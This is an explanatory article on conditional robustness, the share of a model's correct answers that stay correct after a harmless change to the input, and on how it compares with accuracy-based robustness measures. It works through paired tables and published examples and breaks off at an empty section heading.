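# Conditional robustness: measuring whether a model's correct answers survive changes to the input

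## Models, transformations and paired answers

Conditional robustness is the probability that a machine-learning model answers a changed input correctly, given that it answered the original correctly. Researchers measure it in image classifiers, language models and models that write code, usually with changes that a person would regard as harmless, such as shifting a photograph by one pixel, typing a question without its accents or renaming a program's variables. Measuring it requires the model's answers to both the original and the changed version of every item.

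### Models and right answers

For testing, a model is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph or an exam question, and returns an answer f(x). An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list ("cat", "otter", "pedestrian"), and a language model on a multiple-choice test picks a letter. Testing doesn't examine the model's internal workings.

Treating a model as a mathematical function is an idealisation. A function always returns the same output for the same input, but many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The toy case below assumes a model whose answers repeat exactly.

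The ground truth, written y, is the answer that counts as correct. Human annotators usually supply it, and testers take it as given even though annotators make mistakes. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which f(x) = y, so a classifier that labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly has 80% accuracy.

### Transformations

A transformation T is a rule that turns an input x into a changed input T(x). The standard example for images is a one-pixel shift. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that one-pixel changes invisible to a human could alter a network's top answer up to 30% of the time. Transformations can also occur naturally. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, used a video frame as x and a neighbouring frame, a fraction of a second away, as T(x).

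In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered the text of French test questions to imitate hurried typing, dropping accents or apostrophes or hitting a neighbouring key. They made a lightly edited version of each question, then added more edits to produce a heavily edited one. One question asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and again by 10. The language model Qwen3-14B chose the correct option, 300, when a few accents were missing, but switched to a wrong option after one more edit, although the numbers and the options had not changed. The researchers ruled out certain edits that would produce a different word, such as dropping the apostrophe from "d'eux" (of them) to give "deux" (two).

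Four terms describe what a transformation does, or ought to do, to inputs and answers.

A transformation T is label-preserving when T(x) and x have the same right answer, regardless of the model's answers. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) lists small rotations, brightness changes and crops that keep the relevant part of a picture as examples. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru, 2024) gives the counterexample of changing the command "turn left" to "turn right", which changes the correct output.

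A model f is invariant under a transformation T if applying T to the input never changes the output, so f(T(x)) = f(x) for every x. For example, a translation-invariant classifier that labels a figure on the left of a picture as a pedestrian must give the same label when the figure is on the right (*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, 2018).

A model f is equivariant to a transformation T when applying T to the input changes the output by a corresponding transformation S, so that f(T(x)) = S(f(x)). A function that lowers the resolution of an image is equivariant to rotation, because rotating the input rotates the output, and invariance is the special case in which S leaves the output unchanged, as *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) notes.

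A distribution shift is a difference between the population of inputs used to train a model and the population it later has to handle. Gu and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and tested them on video frames without retraining. Accuracy fell by 27% on average.

Label preservation is a property of the task, whereas invariance is a property of the model. A classifier that returned "cat" for every picture would be invariant under every transformation but wrong about every dog. A test of robustness therefore has to record whether the answers are correct as well as whether they change.

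### Testing the same items twice

Suppose testers run a classifier on 1,000 photographs and then on a different 1,000 that have each been shifted by one pixel. It scores 80% on the first set and 78% on the second. The testers can't tell from these scores whether the shift caused the two-point drop or the shifted photographs happened to be harder to classify.

If the testers use the same photographs with and without the shift, each picture is compared with itself, so differences in difficulty between pictures can't explain the result. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a Yiddish language model, compares two models on the same words for the same reason. A paired test controls for how hard each item is, which makes it more powerful (more likely to detect a real difference) than an unpaired test.

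Pairing has a further benefit, and it matters more here. Each item now has a history, and there are only four possible histories. The model can be right both times, right and then wrong, wrong and then right, or wrong both times. Call the counts R (retained), L (lost), G (gained) and W (wrong twice). For an invented case of 1,000 images and a one-pixel shift, the table might look like this:

| | Right after the shift | Wrong after the shift | Total |
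|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before the shift** | R = 720 | L = 80 | 800 |
| **Wrong before the shift** | G = 60 | W = 140 | 200 |
| **Total** | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Both accuracies sit in the margins. With N for the number of pairs, the baseline accuracy, a, is the share of original inputs answered correctly:

a = (R + L) / N = (720 + 80) / 1,000 = 80%

The transformed accuracy, b, is the share of transformed inputs answered correctly:

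b = (R + G) / N = (720 + 60) / 1,000 = 78%

Subtract one from the other and R cancels, which leaves b − a = (G − L) / N, or −20 in 1,000. The fall of two percentage points is therefore the small remainder of two larger movements in opposite directions. The model lost 80 right answers and gained 60, so correctness changed on L + G = 140 images, seven times as many as the net figure of 20 would suggest. (That W is also 140 is a coincidence of the numbers.)

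The table also shows why pairing gives more statistical power. The 860 images in R and W contribute nothing to the difference between the accuracies, which depends only on the 140 images whose result changed. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to testing a limited sample) is about 1.2 percentage points for the paired images. It would be about 1.8 for two separate batches of 1,000 images with the same accuracies.

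Even so, the two-point fall is weak evidence that the shift lowers accuracy in general. *MameLoshnLM* uses McNemar's exact test for paired answers, which ignores R and W and gives the probability that a fair coin would divide the changed items at least as unevenly as L and G. For 80 losses and 60 gains, that probability is about one in ten. A tester could therefore reasonably report "no significant change in accuracy" for a classifier that had lost 80 of its right answers. The report would be correct, because the test measures the balance between losses and gains, not how many of either there were.

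The table records only whether each answer was correct, so it does not show whether an image in W received the same wrong label twice or two different wrong labels.

### What the totals leave open

The accuracies of 80% and 78% imply that L exceeds G by 20, but they don't determine L. The shift might have destroyed 20 right answers and created none, which would give R = 780, L = 20, G = 0 and W = 200. It might instead have destroyed 220 and created 200, which would give R = 580, L = 220, G = 200 and W = 0. These tables describe very different classifiers, but both have the same margins as the toy case.

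Published results often leave readers in this position. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) works through a case in which a language model can change its own answer after being asked to review it. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right before the review and 183 after it, so corruptions (right answers turned wrong) must outnumber corrections by eight. The review might have fixed any number of the nine answers that were wrong at the start, from none to all of them, so there could be anywhere from 8 to 17 corruptions, and finding the exact number would require the item-by-item records.

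A model's accuracy can rise after a transformation even though it loses some answers it previously got right. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) tested models that read a description of a circuit and write assertions, formal statements that engineers use to check the circuit's behaviour. One transformation replaced the names in the description with neutral ones such as "id_000", which has no effect on what the circuit does. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite handled 159 of 295 behaviours correctly with the original names and 188 with the new ones. Its accuracy rose by almost ten points because it gained 60 behaviours and lost 31 that it had previously got right. The 295 behaviours came from only 40 programs, so the exact figures deserve caution, but the model ran without random sampling, so the 31 losses are not an artefact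 of rerunning it.

Total accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same table to a change in the model, comparing language models with versions that developers had compressed to save memory. Of 1,707 comparisons, 145 had exactly equal accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of those 145 some answers had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, on 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right. McNemar's test gives p = 1 for this case, meaning no evidence of a change in accuracy, even though a third of the answers changed between right and wrong. The case is an outlier from a noisy part of the data, and with so few questions equal counts can easily arise by chance. In the typical comparison among the 145, about 7% of items changed.

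When the input changes, more recent language models can also keep the same average accuracy while their success on individual questions shifts. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put a long run of invented words in front of test questions and asked each question many times to separate the effect of this padding from ordinary randomness. GPT-4.1 averaged 78.0% on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the padding did not change that average. However, its success rate on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 percentage points, after a correction for random variation. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with average movements between 1.4 and 4.9 points on four tests, and its overall accuracy moved by less than one point on each. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds a similar result for rewording. It compares answers to the original questions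 with the majority answer over several paraphrases, and traces much of the apparent stability to errors that offset one another.

Losses and gains come surprisingly close to balancing. On a test with four options, there are three ways for a right answer to become wrong and only one for a wrong answer to become right. A decent model also has more right answers to lose, so one would expect L to be far larger than G. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports the same near-balance in compressed models and explains it by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. Margins are narrower when the model is wrong; for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on a broad knowledge test, they averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. A small disturbance overturns narrow margins more easily, and under one compression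 scheme 13.2% of that model's wrong answers changed, against 5.0% of its right ones. Somewhat more than a third of the wrong answers that change become correct. Together these two effects bring gains roughly level with losses.

Dutta and colleagues disturbed the model rather than the input, so their account applies to transformations only by analogy. The French experiment supports half of their account. For each model, Yu and colleagues sorted by margin the questions it had answered correctly. In all six models, the answers that turned wrong were concentrated in the quarter with the narrowest margins. Overall accuracy under the heavier edits fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 points.

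A near-balance of this kind is good news for someone who cares only about the average score. It is less reassuring to someone who has already checked the classifier on the unshifted images and come to depend on the 800 it got right, since 60 new successes on other images don't fix the ones that now fail. That person needs to know how many of the 800 right answers survived, which the top row of the table shows and the overall scores of 80% and 78% do not.

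## The definition of conditional robustness

The toy classifier labelled 800 photographs correctly before the one-pixel shift and 720 of those correctly after it. Its conditional robustness is 720 / 800 = 90%, the share of its right answers that stayed right. The remaining 10% is its loss rate, the share that became wrong.

Gu and colleagues defined this quantity in 2019 for any model f and any transformation T (they write the transformation as d):

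CR = P(f(T(x)) = y | f(x) = y)

P is the probability over inputs x, each paired with its correct answer y, drawn at random from the population the tester is interested in. The expression f(T(x)) = y means that the model answers the transformed input correctly, and f(x) = y means that it answers the original correctly. The vertical bar means "given that", so the calculation includes only inputs whose original version the model answered correctly.

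A conditional probability is the probability that both things happen, divided by the probability of the condition. In a test on N pairs, the model is right both times on R / N of them and right on the original on (R + L) / N. N cancels in the division, which leaves the count form:

CR = R / (R + L)

Aditi uses the count form and calls it conditional robustness. When the circuit descriptions had neutral names, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite still correctly handled 128 of the 159 behaviours it had originally got right, so its conditional robustness was 80.5%, even though its overall accuracy rose.

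The same label y appears on both sides of the conditioning bar, so the definition assumes that the transformation preserves the label. If the transformation changed the label, a model that correctly changed its answer would count as failing.

If each input has only one correct output, an answer that stays correct must also stay the same, so CR equals the model's consistency on the inputs it originally got right. CR and consistency can differ in tasks such as Aditi's, where engineers can write the same assertion in several ways. Aditi's scoring program accepts any triggering condition that is logically equivalent to the reference, so a model could word an assertion differently after the renaming and still be marked correct.

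The reason for excluding inputs that the model originally got wrong depends on the test. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff et al. (2021) tested traffic-sign classifiers and counted an image as robust only if the label stayed correct under every variation in a range, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees. They excluded originally wrong images as "trivially non-robust", since the range includes zero rotation, where these images already fail. That reasoning doesn't apply to a test of a single transformation, because the transformation can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Such a test leaves out originally wrong images because it measures whether correct answers survive the change, and the model gave no correct answer for those images.

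### One quantity under several names

Gu and colleagues also describe CR as "conditional accuracy", while Aditi calls the loss rate "invariance failure". Research on adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to make a model fail, often reports the loss rate as the "attack success rate". *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of altered language tasks, divides by the number of originally correct inputs. Its printed formula divides item by item inside a sum, which would divide by zero whenever the model was wrong to begin with, so it makes sense only as one count divided by another. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also restricts the rate to originally correct inputs, to separate the attack's effect from mistakes the model makes anyway. An attack can search for a different damaging change for each input, so its success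 rate is usually higher than the loss rate under a fixed rule such as a one-pixel shift.

The same ratio appears in research on software updates, where developers replace the model and keep the input the same. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) defines "backward trust compatibility" as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right.

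Other measures resemble the loss rate but have a different denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), also about model updates, divides the number of lost answers by all N items and calls the result the "negative flip rate". Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, do the same with changes to the input. They took 677 school mathematics problems and either swapped the characters' names or rewrote the numbers, so that "$5" became "5 dollars". The language model Mistral-7B solved 305 problems in their original form but not in their altered form, so they report a flip rate of 305 / 677, or 45.1%. The loss rate is higher unless the model solved all 677 original problems. If it had solved 500, the loss rate would be 305 / 500, or 61%.

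Dividing by N can also rank models misleadingly. A model that answers 200 of 1,000 originals correctly and gets all 200 wrong after the input changes has a flip rate of 20%. A second model that answers 900 correctly and gets 225 of those wrong after the change has a flip rate of 22.5%. The second model looks slightly less stable, although it kept three quarters of its correct answers and the first kept none.

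Some measures don't depend on correctness. Azulay and Weiss counted every change in a network's top answer, including a change from one wrong label to another. *BlurNet* (2019), which concerns attacks on image classifiers, uses the same kind of count but calls it the attack success rate. In the toy case, the label must have changed on the 140 images in L and G, and it may have changed on the 140 in W. The share of labels that changed is therefore between 14% and 28%, compared with a loss rate of 10%.

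| Calculation | Toy case | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| R / (R + L) | 90% | conditional robustness, conditional accuracy |
| L / (R + L) | 10% | loss rate, invariance failure, attack success rate |
| L / N | 8% | negative flip rate, flip rate |
| Changed outputs / N | 14% to 28% | top-1 change, attack success rate |

A reader who sees one of these names in a paper needs to check the formula, especially the denominator, before comparing the figure with others.

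### Where the right answers after the change come from

After the transformation, a right answer is either one that the model retained or one that it gained. The retained answers make up a share a × CR of all the items, because the model starts with a share a and keeps a fraction CR of it. The gained answers come from the remaining share, 1 − a, of which the model recovers a fraction equal to its recovery rate, G / (G + W). Adding the two gives the transformed accuracy:

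b = a × CR + (1 − a) × recovery rate

The toy classifier recovers 60 of its 200 wrong answers, a rate of 0.3. Therefore b = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, which matches the original table.

In the equation, b is a weighted average of CR and the recovery rate, with the baseline accuracy setting the weights. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had a baseline of only 53.9%, so the recovery rate had nearly half the weight. The model recovered 60 of the 136 behaviours it had got wrong, or 44.1%, which outweighed the loss of almost a fifth of its right answers.

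A model with few wrong answers can't make up for its losses this way. If it starts at 95% accuracy and loses a tenth of its right answers, it loses 9.5 percentage points and can regain at most 5, so its accuracy must fall by at least 4.5 points. By contrast, the toy classifier could lose 10% of its right answers with no change in accuracy if it recovered 40% of its wrong answers instead of 30%.

### What two accuracies can establish

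Many publications give only a and b. The equation then has two unknowns, CR and the recovery rate, and many pairs of values satisfy it. Both rates must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the possible pairs.

CR is lowest when as many items as possible are lost, meaning right before the change and wrong after it. The share of lost items can't exceed a, the share right before, or 1 − b, the share wrong after. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) proves this limit for two versions of a model, and the same proof works for two versions of an input. The share retained is a minus the share lost, so it is at least max(0, a + b − 1).

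The highest possible CR corresponds to the greatest possible number of retained answers. These were right both times, so their share can't exceed either a or b. Dividing both limits by a gives

max(0, a + b − 1) / a ≤ CR ≤ min(1, b / a)

For the toy accuracies of 80% and 78%, CR could be anything from 0.58 / 0.8 = 0.725 to 0.78 / 0.8 = 0.975. The earlier alternative tables have these accuracies and give the two ends of this range, the lower with 220 losses and the upper with 20.

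When accuracy falls and the two accuracies add up to at least 100%, the distance between the bounds is (1 − a) / a, which depends only on the baseline. This distance is 25 percentage points at a baseline of 80% but about one point at 99%, so the two accuracies nearly determine CR for a model that was almost always right before the change. In the earlier case of GPT-4 reviewing its own answers, 191 of 200 were right before and 183 after, so between 91.1% and 95.8% of the right answers survived. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite started much lower, and its accuracies of 53.9% before and 63.7% after allow any CR from 32.7% to 100%. Its actual CR, 80.5%, can be calculated only from the item-by-item results.

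Two accuracies are enough to calculate CR in the special case where the test's design prevents wrong answers from becoming right. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* attacks only the inputs that the model originally got right and counts the rest as wrong afterwards. The recovery rate is therefore zero, and CR equals its upper bound, b / a.

Political scientists use the same equation to study elections. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, describe precincts where officials publish a candidate's share of the vote and the share of voters who are Black. The candidate's vote share is a weighted average of support among Black voters and support among other voters, and the published figures don't reveal either level of support. The share of voters who are Black corresponds to a, the candidate's vote share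 to b, support among Black voters to CR, and support among other voters to the recovery rate. The bounds on CR have the same form as those Duncan and Davis published for this problem in 1953.

Election researchers try to learn more by comparing many precincts, and a reader of robustness results could try the same. Suppose a paper lists accuracy before (a) and after (b) a transformation for each of 50 school subjects. The reader could plot b against a, fit a straight line and extend it to a = 100%. The recovery rate has no weight at that point, so the height of the line would be an estimate of CR.

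This works if CR and the recovery rate don't vary systematically with the difficulty of the subject. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) shows how wrong the result can be when this kind of assumption fails. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in the North Carolina counties that had more Black residents. A straight line fitted to the county results would suggest that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. His additional support came from white voters, who backed him more strongly in counties with larger Black populations.

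A similar dependence is likely in tests of models. In the French typing experiment, the answers that turned wrong were mostly ones with narrow margins, and a model plausibly has more of these in subjects it finds difficult. Right answers would then survive more often in easy subjects, and a fitted line that is influenced most by those subjects would overestimate CR. Kuriwaki and McCartan found a comparable error when they tested such methods on elections for two offices. The methods underestimated how many people split their votes between parties, partly because these voters were scarcest in the districts with the most influence on the fitted line.

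Extra assumptions can still be useful. Jiang and colleagues allowed support within each group to vary with the make-up of the precinct. In the datasets that passed their checks, this narrowed the 1953 bounds by about 45% on average, and the narrower range contained the true value more than 97% of the time. But election researchers use these methods because they legally can't see how individuals voted. Model testers already have the result for every item, so publishing the four counts would make the estimation unnecessary.

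### Extreme models

Simple imaginary models help show what a given value of CR can mean. The classifiers in the table below sort photographs into ten equally common classes, except the one that chooses between two options.

| Model | a | b | CR | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cat" | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | undefined |
| Results before and after are independent | 80% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
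| Always picks the first of two options, and T swaps them | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Never right on the originals | 0% | 5% | undefined | 5% |

A high conditional robustness (CR) means that the model's correct answers stay correct when the input changes, however few of them there are. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right about every cat, and it stays right after any label-preserving transformation. It has the same CR as a perfect classifier, although its accuracy is no better than chance, so CR must be reported alongside baseline accuracy.

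If a model's results before and after the change are independent, getting the original right doesn't affect its chance of getting the transformed version right, so CR equals b. With the toy accuracies, an independent model would retain 624 of its 800 right answers, or 78%. The toy classifier retained 720, so its CR of 90% is better judged against 78% than against zero. Because b lies between CR and the recovery rate, CR exceeds b whenever the model is more likely to get the transformed version right after getting the original right than after getting it wrong. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite fits this pattern, with a CR of 80.5%, a transformed accuracy of 63.7% and a recovery rate of 44.1%.

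CR can also fall below b. Suppose a test has two options per question, with the right one listed first half the time, and a model always picks the first option. If answers are scored by content rather than position, swapping the options flips whether each answer is correct, so accuracy stays at 50% but CR is zero. Like the classifier that always answers "cat", this model doesn't use the content of its input, but it gets the opposite score because the transformation changes the one feature that determines its answer.

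If a model has no right answers on the originals, R + L = 0 and its CR is 0 / 0. This should be recorded as undefined, because 0% would imply that the model lost its right answers and 100% would imply that it kept them. CR is also coarse when a model has few right answers on the originals. With three, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

### Which version counts as the original

The definition treats the two versions of an input differently, so swapping them can change the result. Starting from the transformed images in the toy case, the classifier is right on 780, and it is also right on the unshifted versions of 720 of those. The reversed conditional is therefore

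R / (R + G) = 720 / 780 = 92.3%

compared with a CR of 90%. If T can be undone, as when one shifts the picture back by a pixel, this is the conditional robustness of the reverse transformation. Both ratios have R on top, so the reversed figure equals CR × a / b. They agree when the two accuracies are equal, and the reversed figure is higher when accuracy falls.

For the neighbouring video frames that Gu and colleagues used, the choice hardly matters. Either frame could be treated as the original, and a and b should be nearly the same because the frames come from the same videos and are about equally hard to classify.

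The direction of the conditional matters a great deal in Aditi's renaming test. Of the 188 behaviours that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite handled correctly with neutral names, it also handled 128 correctly with the original descriptive names, so the reversed conditional is only 68.1%. An engineer who switched from descriptive names to neutral ones would lose about one success in five, while one who switched the other way would lose nearly one in three.

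Sometimes the choice of which version counts as the original is arbitrary. Han and colleagues treat "$5" as the original and "5 dollars" as the altered form only because the published problems use the dollar sign. Someone who wants to know how the model handles both styles has no reason to prefer one direction and could report both ratios. The choice is easier when people have already relied on one version. If a company tested its classifier on clean photographs and now has to use a camera with a smeared lens, the clean photographs are the natural starting point because the company expects to keep the successes it measured on them.

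A high CR can also mislead someone who mainly sees the model's errors, because many of those errors may be new. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* therefore pairs its version of CR with a second score, the share of errors after the change that were already errors before it, W / (L + W). In the toy case this is 140 / 220, or 64%, so more than a third of the errors are new. The gap between the two scores can be much wider for very accurate models. A classifier that is right on 990 of 1,000 originals, then loses nine and gains nine, keeps 99.1% of its right answers, but nine of its ten errors after the change are new.

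## How it differs from accuracy under distribution shift

Accuracy under distribution shift is the share of right answers a model gives on inputs that differ from its training data. Testers usually compare it with the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and treat a small gap as a sign of robustness. That comparison uses two totals, a and b. Conditional robustness (CR) tracks individual items, so it depends on which answers were right as well as how many.

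Some shifted inputs are altered copies of the originals, so the tester has paired results but compares only the totals. Other shifted inputs have no counterpart among the originals, so only the totals can be compared.

### The main measures based on totals

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so they compare each classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption. If b is the accuracy at a given severity, and each sum runs over the five severities, then

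corruption error = Σ(1 − b) / Σ(1 − b for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7%.

A classifier can have a low corruption error simply because it makes few errors on any images, clean or corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the error on clean images, 1 − a, from each corrupted error. Since (1 − b) − (1 − a) = a − b, the formula becomes

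relative corruption error = Σ(a − b) / Σ(a − b for AlexNet)

Suppose the one-pixel shift in the toy case has a single severity and lowers AlexNet's accuracy from 60% to 55%. The toy classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, so its corruption error is 22 / 45, or 49%, and its relative corruption error is 2 / 5, or 40%. Neither figure would change under the two alternative tables given earlier, with 20 losses and with 220, because the accuracies are the same.

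The performance drop rate expresses the fall in accuracy as a fraction of the baseline:

performance drop rate = 1 − b / a

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, introduced the drop rate to compare language models across tasks with very different baseline scores. A fall from 80% to 60% is a drop rate of 25%, while a fall from 40% to 20% is 50%. The researchers altered the instruction given to the model, for example by adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms or appending the pointless phrase "and true is true". A negative drop rate means that the score improved, as when GPT-4 averaged −3% on one test of logical inference. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) uses the same formula, based on the ratio of right answers under the altered instruction to right answers under the original one.

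The third common measure, effective robustness, compares a model with other models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but part of its score there reflects its higher standard accuracy. To separate the two, the researchers took 78 classifiers trained without any special robustness technique and plotted accuracy on the shifted test against accuracy on the standard test. After rescaling both axes, they fitted a straight line. The line gives β(a), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is a, and

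effective robustness = b − β(a)

A model five points above the line has an effective robustness of five points. Few of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested had much effective robustness. The main exceptions were trained on far more data than usual, and one of these was 2.1 points above the line. But more data didn't always help. A network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

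A training technique can also raise effective robustness while making the model worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in b that the technique produces. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But versions of ResNet-50 trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary version.

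Effective robustness depends on which models researchers use to fit the line, so a model's score can change when they choose a different group. CR requires only the model's own results. The two measures can also rank models differently. If the 80%-to-75% and 90%-to-76% models had been tested on paired inputs, the bounds from the previous section would put the first model's CR between 69% and 94% and the second's between 73% and 84%, so either could have kept the larger share of its correct answers.

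### Why the drop rate understates losses

The toy classifier's drop rate is 1 − 78 / 80 = 2.5%, although its loss rate is 10%. The difference comes from the gained answers. Writing both accuracies as counts gives

b / a = (R + G) / (R + L) = R / (R + L) + G / (R + L)

The first term on the right is CR and the second can't be negative, which is why b / a is an upper bound on CR. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

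performance drop rate = loss rate − G / (R + L)

In the toy case, the 60 gained answers amount to 7.5% of the 800 that were right originally, and 10% − 7.5% = 2.5%.

A drop rate of 30% on paired inputs means that accuracy fell by 30% of its original value, so the model must have lost at least 30% of its right answers. A drop rate near zero establishes very little about losses, because they may have been offset by answers that changed from wrong to right.

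The result also depends on whether testers calculate the drop rate from totals or question by question. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) examines the question-by-question method, in which testers compare each question's original score with its average score over several altered versions, then average the drop rates. Testers leave out any question that was wrong originally but right after the change, because its drop rate would require dividing by zero. With one altered version per question, each lost answer scores 100%, while retained answers and those wrong twice score zero. On the toy data, the average would be 80 lost answers divided by the 940 remaining questions, or 8.5%. The drop rate calculated from totals is 2.5%, and neither figure is the loss rate.

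Ackerman and colleagues also object that the drop rate gives improvements more weight than equal declines. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%. A few large improvements from low baselines can therefore dominate an average. This may explain an odd result in *PromptRobust*, where Zhu and colleagues tested Vicuna on instructions designed to mislead a different model. For one type of attack, the average drop rate was −139%, with a standard deviation of 567 percentage points.

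As an alternative, Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions. For an original score p and an altered score q, their version is

h = (2 arcsin √q − 2 arcsin √p) / π

The measure h runs from −1 to 1 and gives equal rises and falls the same magnitude with opposite signs. When each question has one altered version and each answer is either right or wrong, h is −1 for a lost answer, +1 for a gained one and 0 otherwise. The average of h is then b − a, and the average of its absolute value is the correctness flip rate, (L + G) / N. The researchers report both averages. For the language model Llama 3 70B on factual questions with several altered versions, the average of h was −0.04 but the average of its absolute value was 0.15, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the first average.

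For yes-or-no questions, a published flip rate and the two accuracies are enough to calculate the loss rate without item-by-item results. *TIVS* (2026), which studies changes to models' internal representations of images, points out that changing a yes-or-no answer always changes whether it is correct. The flip rate, or share of answers that changed, is therefore (L + G) / N. Since a − b = (L − G) / N, adding the two and halving the result gives L / N. If the toy test had used yes-or-no questions, its flip rate would have been 14%. With accuracy falling by two points, the model would have lost correct answers on (14% + 2%) / 2 = 8% of all items. Dividing by the baseline accuracy of 80% gives the loss rate of 10%.

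### Neighbouring video frames

For the video frames that Gu and colleagues used, comparing totals gives almost no information. They took 56,209 frames from separate shots as anchor frames and compared each with the five frames before it and the five after, at 15 frames per second. As noted earlier, a and b should be nearly the same for such frames. If testers counted every pair in both directions, the two accuracies would be exactly equal.

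Equal accuracies mean that L = G but don't determine how large L is. The most accurate classifier in the study labelled 88.7% of the anchor frames correctly. If it had been equally accurate on neighbouring frames, it could have kept all its correct answers or lost up to 12.7% of them. Gu and colleagues therefore reject relative corruption error for this purpose, since a − b would be about zero for every model, and use CR instead. They found that frames closer together in time were more likely to both be classified correctly.

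Another study of video frames, *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), did find large falls in accuracy. It used 57,897 images in 3,139 groups that human annotators had checked for similarity, and median accuracy fell by 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. These results don't contradict the argument about equal difficulty, because the second accuracy has a stricter definition. Taori and colleagues describe it as counting the worst frame near each anchor, so one mistake on any nearby frame makes the whole group count as wrong.

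If the anchor counts as one of those frames, a group whose anchor was wrong can't become right. G is then zero, so b / a equals the worst-case conditional robustness. A measure based on totals can give the same information as a paired one when the test rules out gains.

### New photographs

Accuracy can be measured on a newly collected test set, but CR is undefined there. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process used to build the ImageNet test set. They took new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the 10,000 new photographs. The best one scored 82.9% on the old set and 72.2% on the new one.

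The classifier's accuracy was 82.9% on the old photographs and 72.2% on the new ones, a drop rate of 1 − 72.2 / 82.9 = 12.9%. This doesn't mean it lost 12.9% of its right answers, since the classifier hadn't changed and would presumably still label the old photographs as before. No new photograph is a transformed version of an old one, so there is no T, no pair of answers to compare before and after a change, and none of the four counts exists.

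A tester could invent pairs by matching old and new photographs at random. Whether the model was right on an old photograph would then be unrelated to whether it was right on the new one, so the resulting "CR" would be close to b, or 72.2%. Matching photographs of the same kind of object might give a higher figure, because some objects are easier to recognise than others. Both figures would depend on how the tester chose the pairs and would not measure whether right answers survive a change.

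The missing pairs also make it harder to explain the fall in accuracy. Recht and colleagues thought chance an unlikely cause, because a sample of 10,000 photographs gives a margin of error of only about one point. They also found little sign that years of development had tuned classifiers to the old photographs. Such tuning should have made the newest models gain less on the new set than on the old one, but each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models stayed in almost the same order. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, accuracy returned almost to its original level. A paired test avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers on a photograph and on a changed version of it.

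Effective robustness suits new test sets because it needs only two accuracies for each model. Taori and colleagues found that a line relating these accuracies fitted the results on the new photographs almost perfectly, so they could identify models that did unusually well on the new set without tracking individual answers.

### Rewriting circuit descriptions

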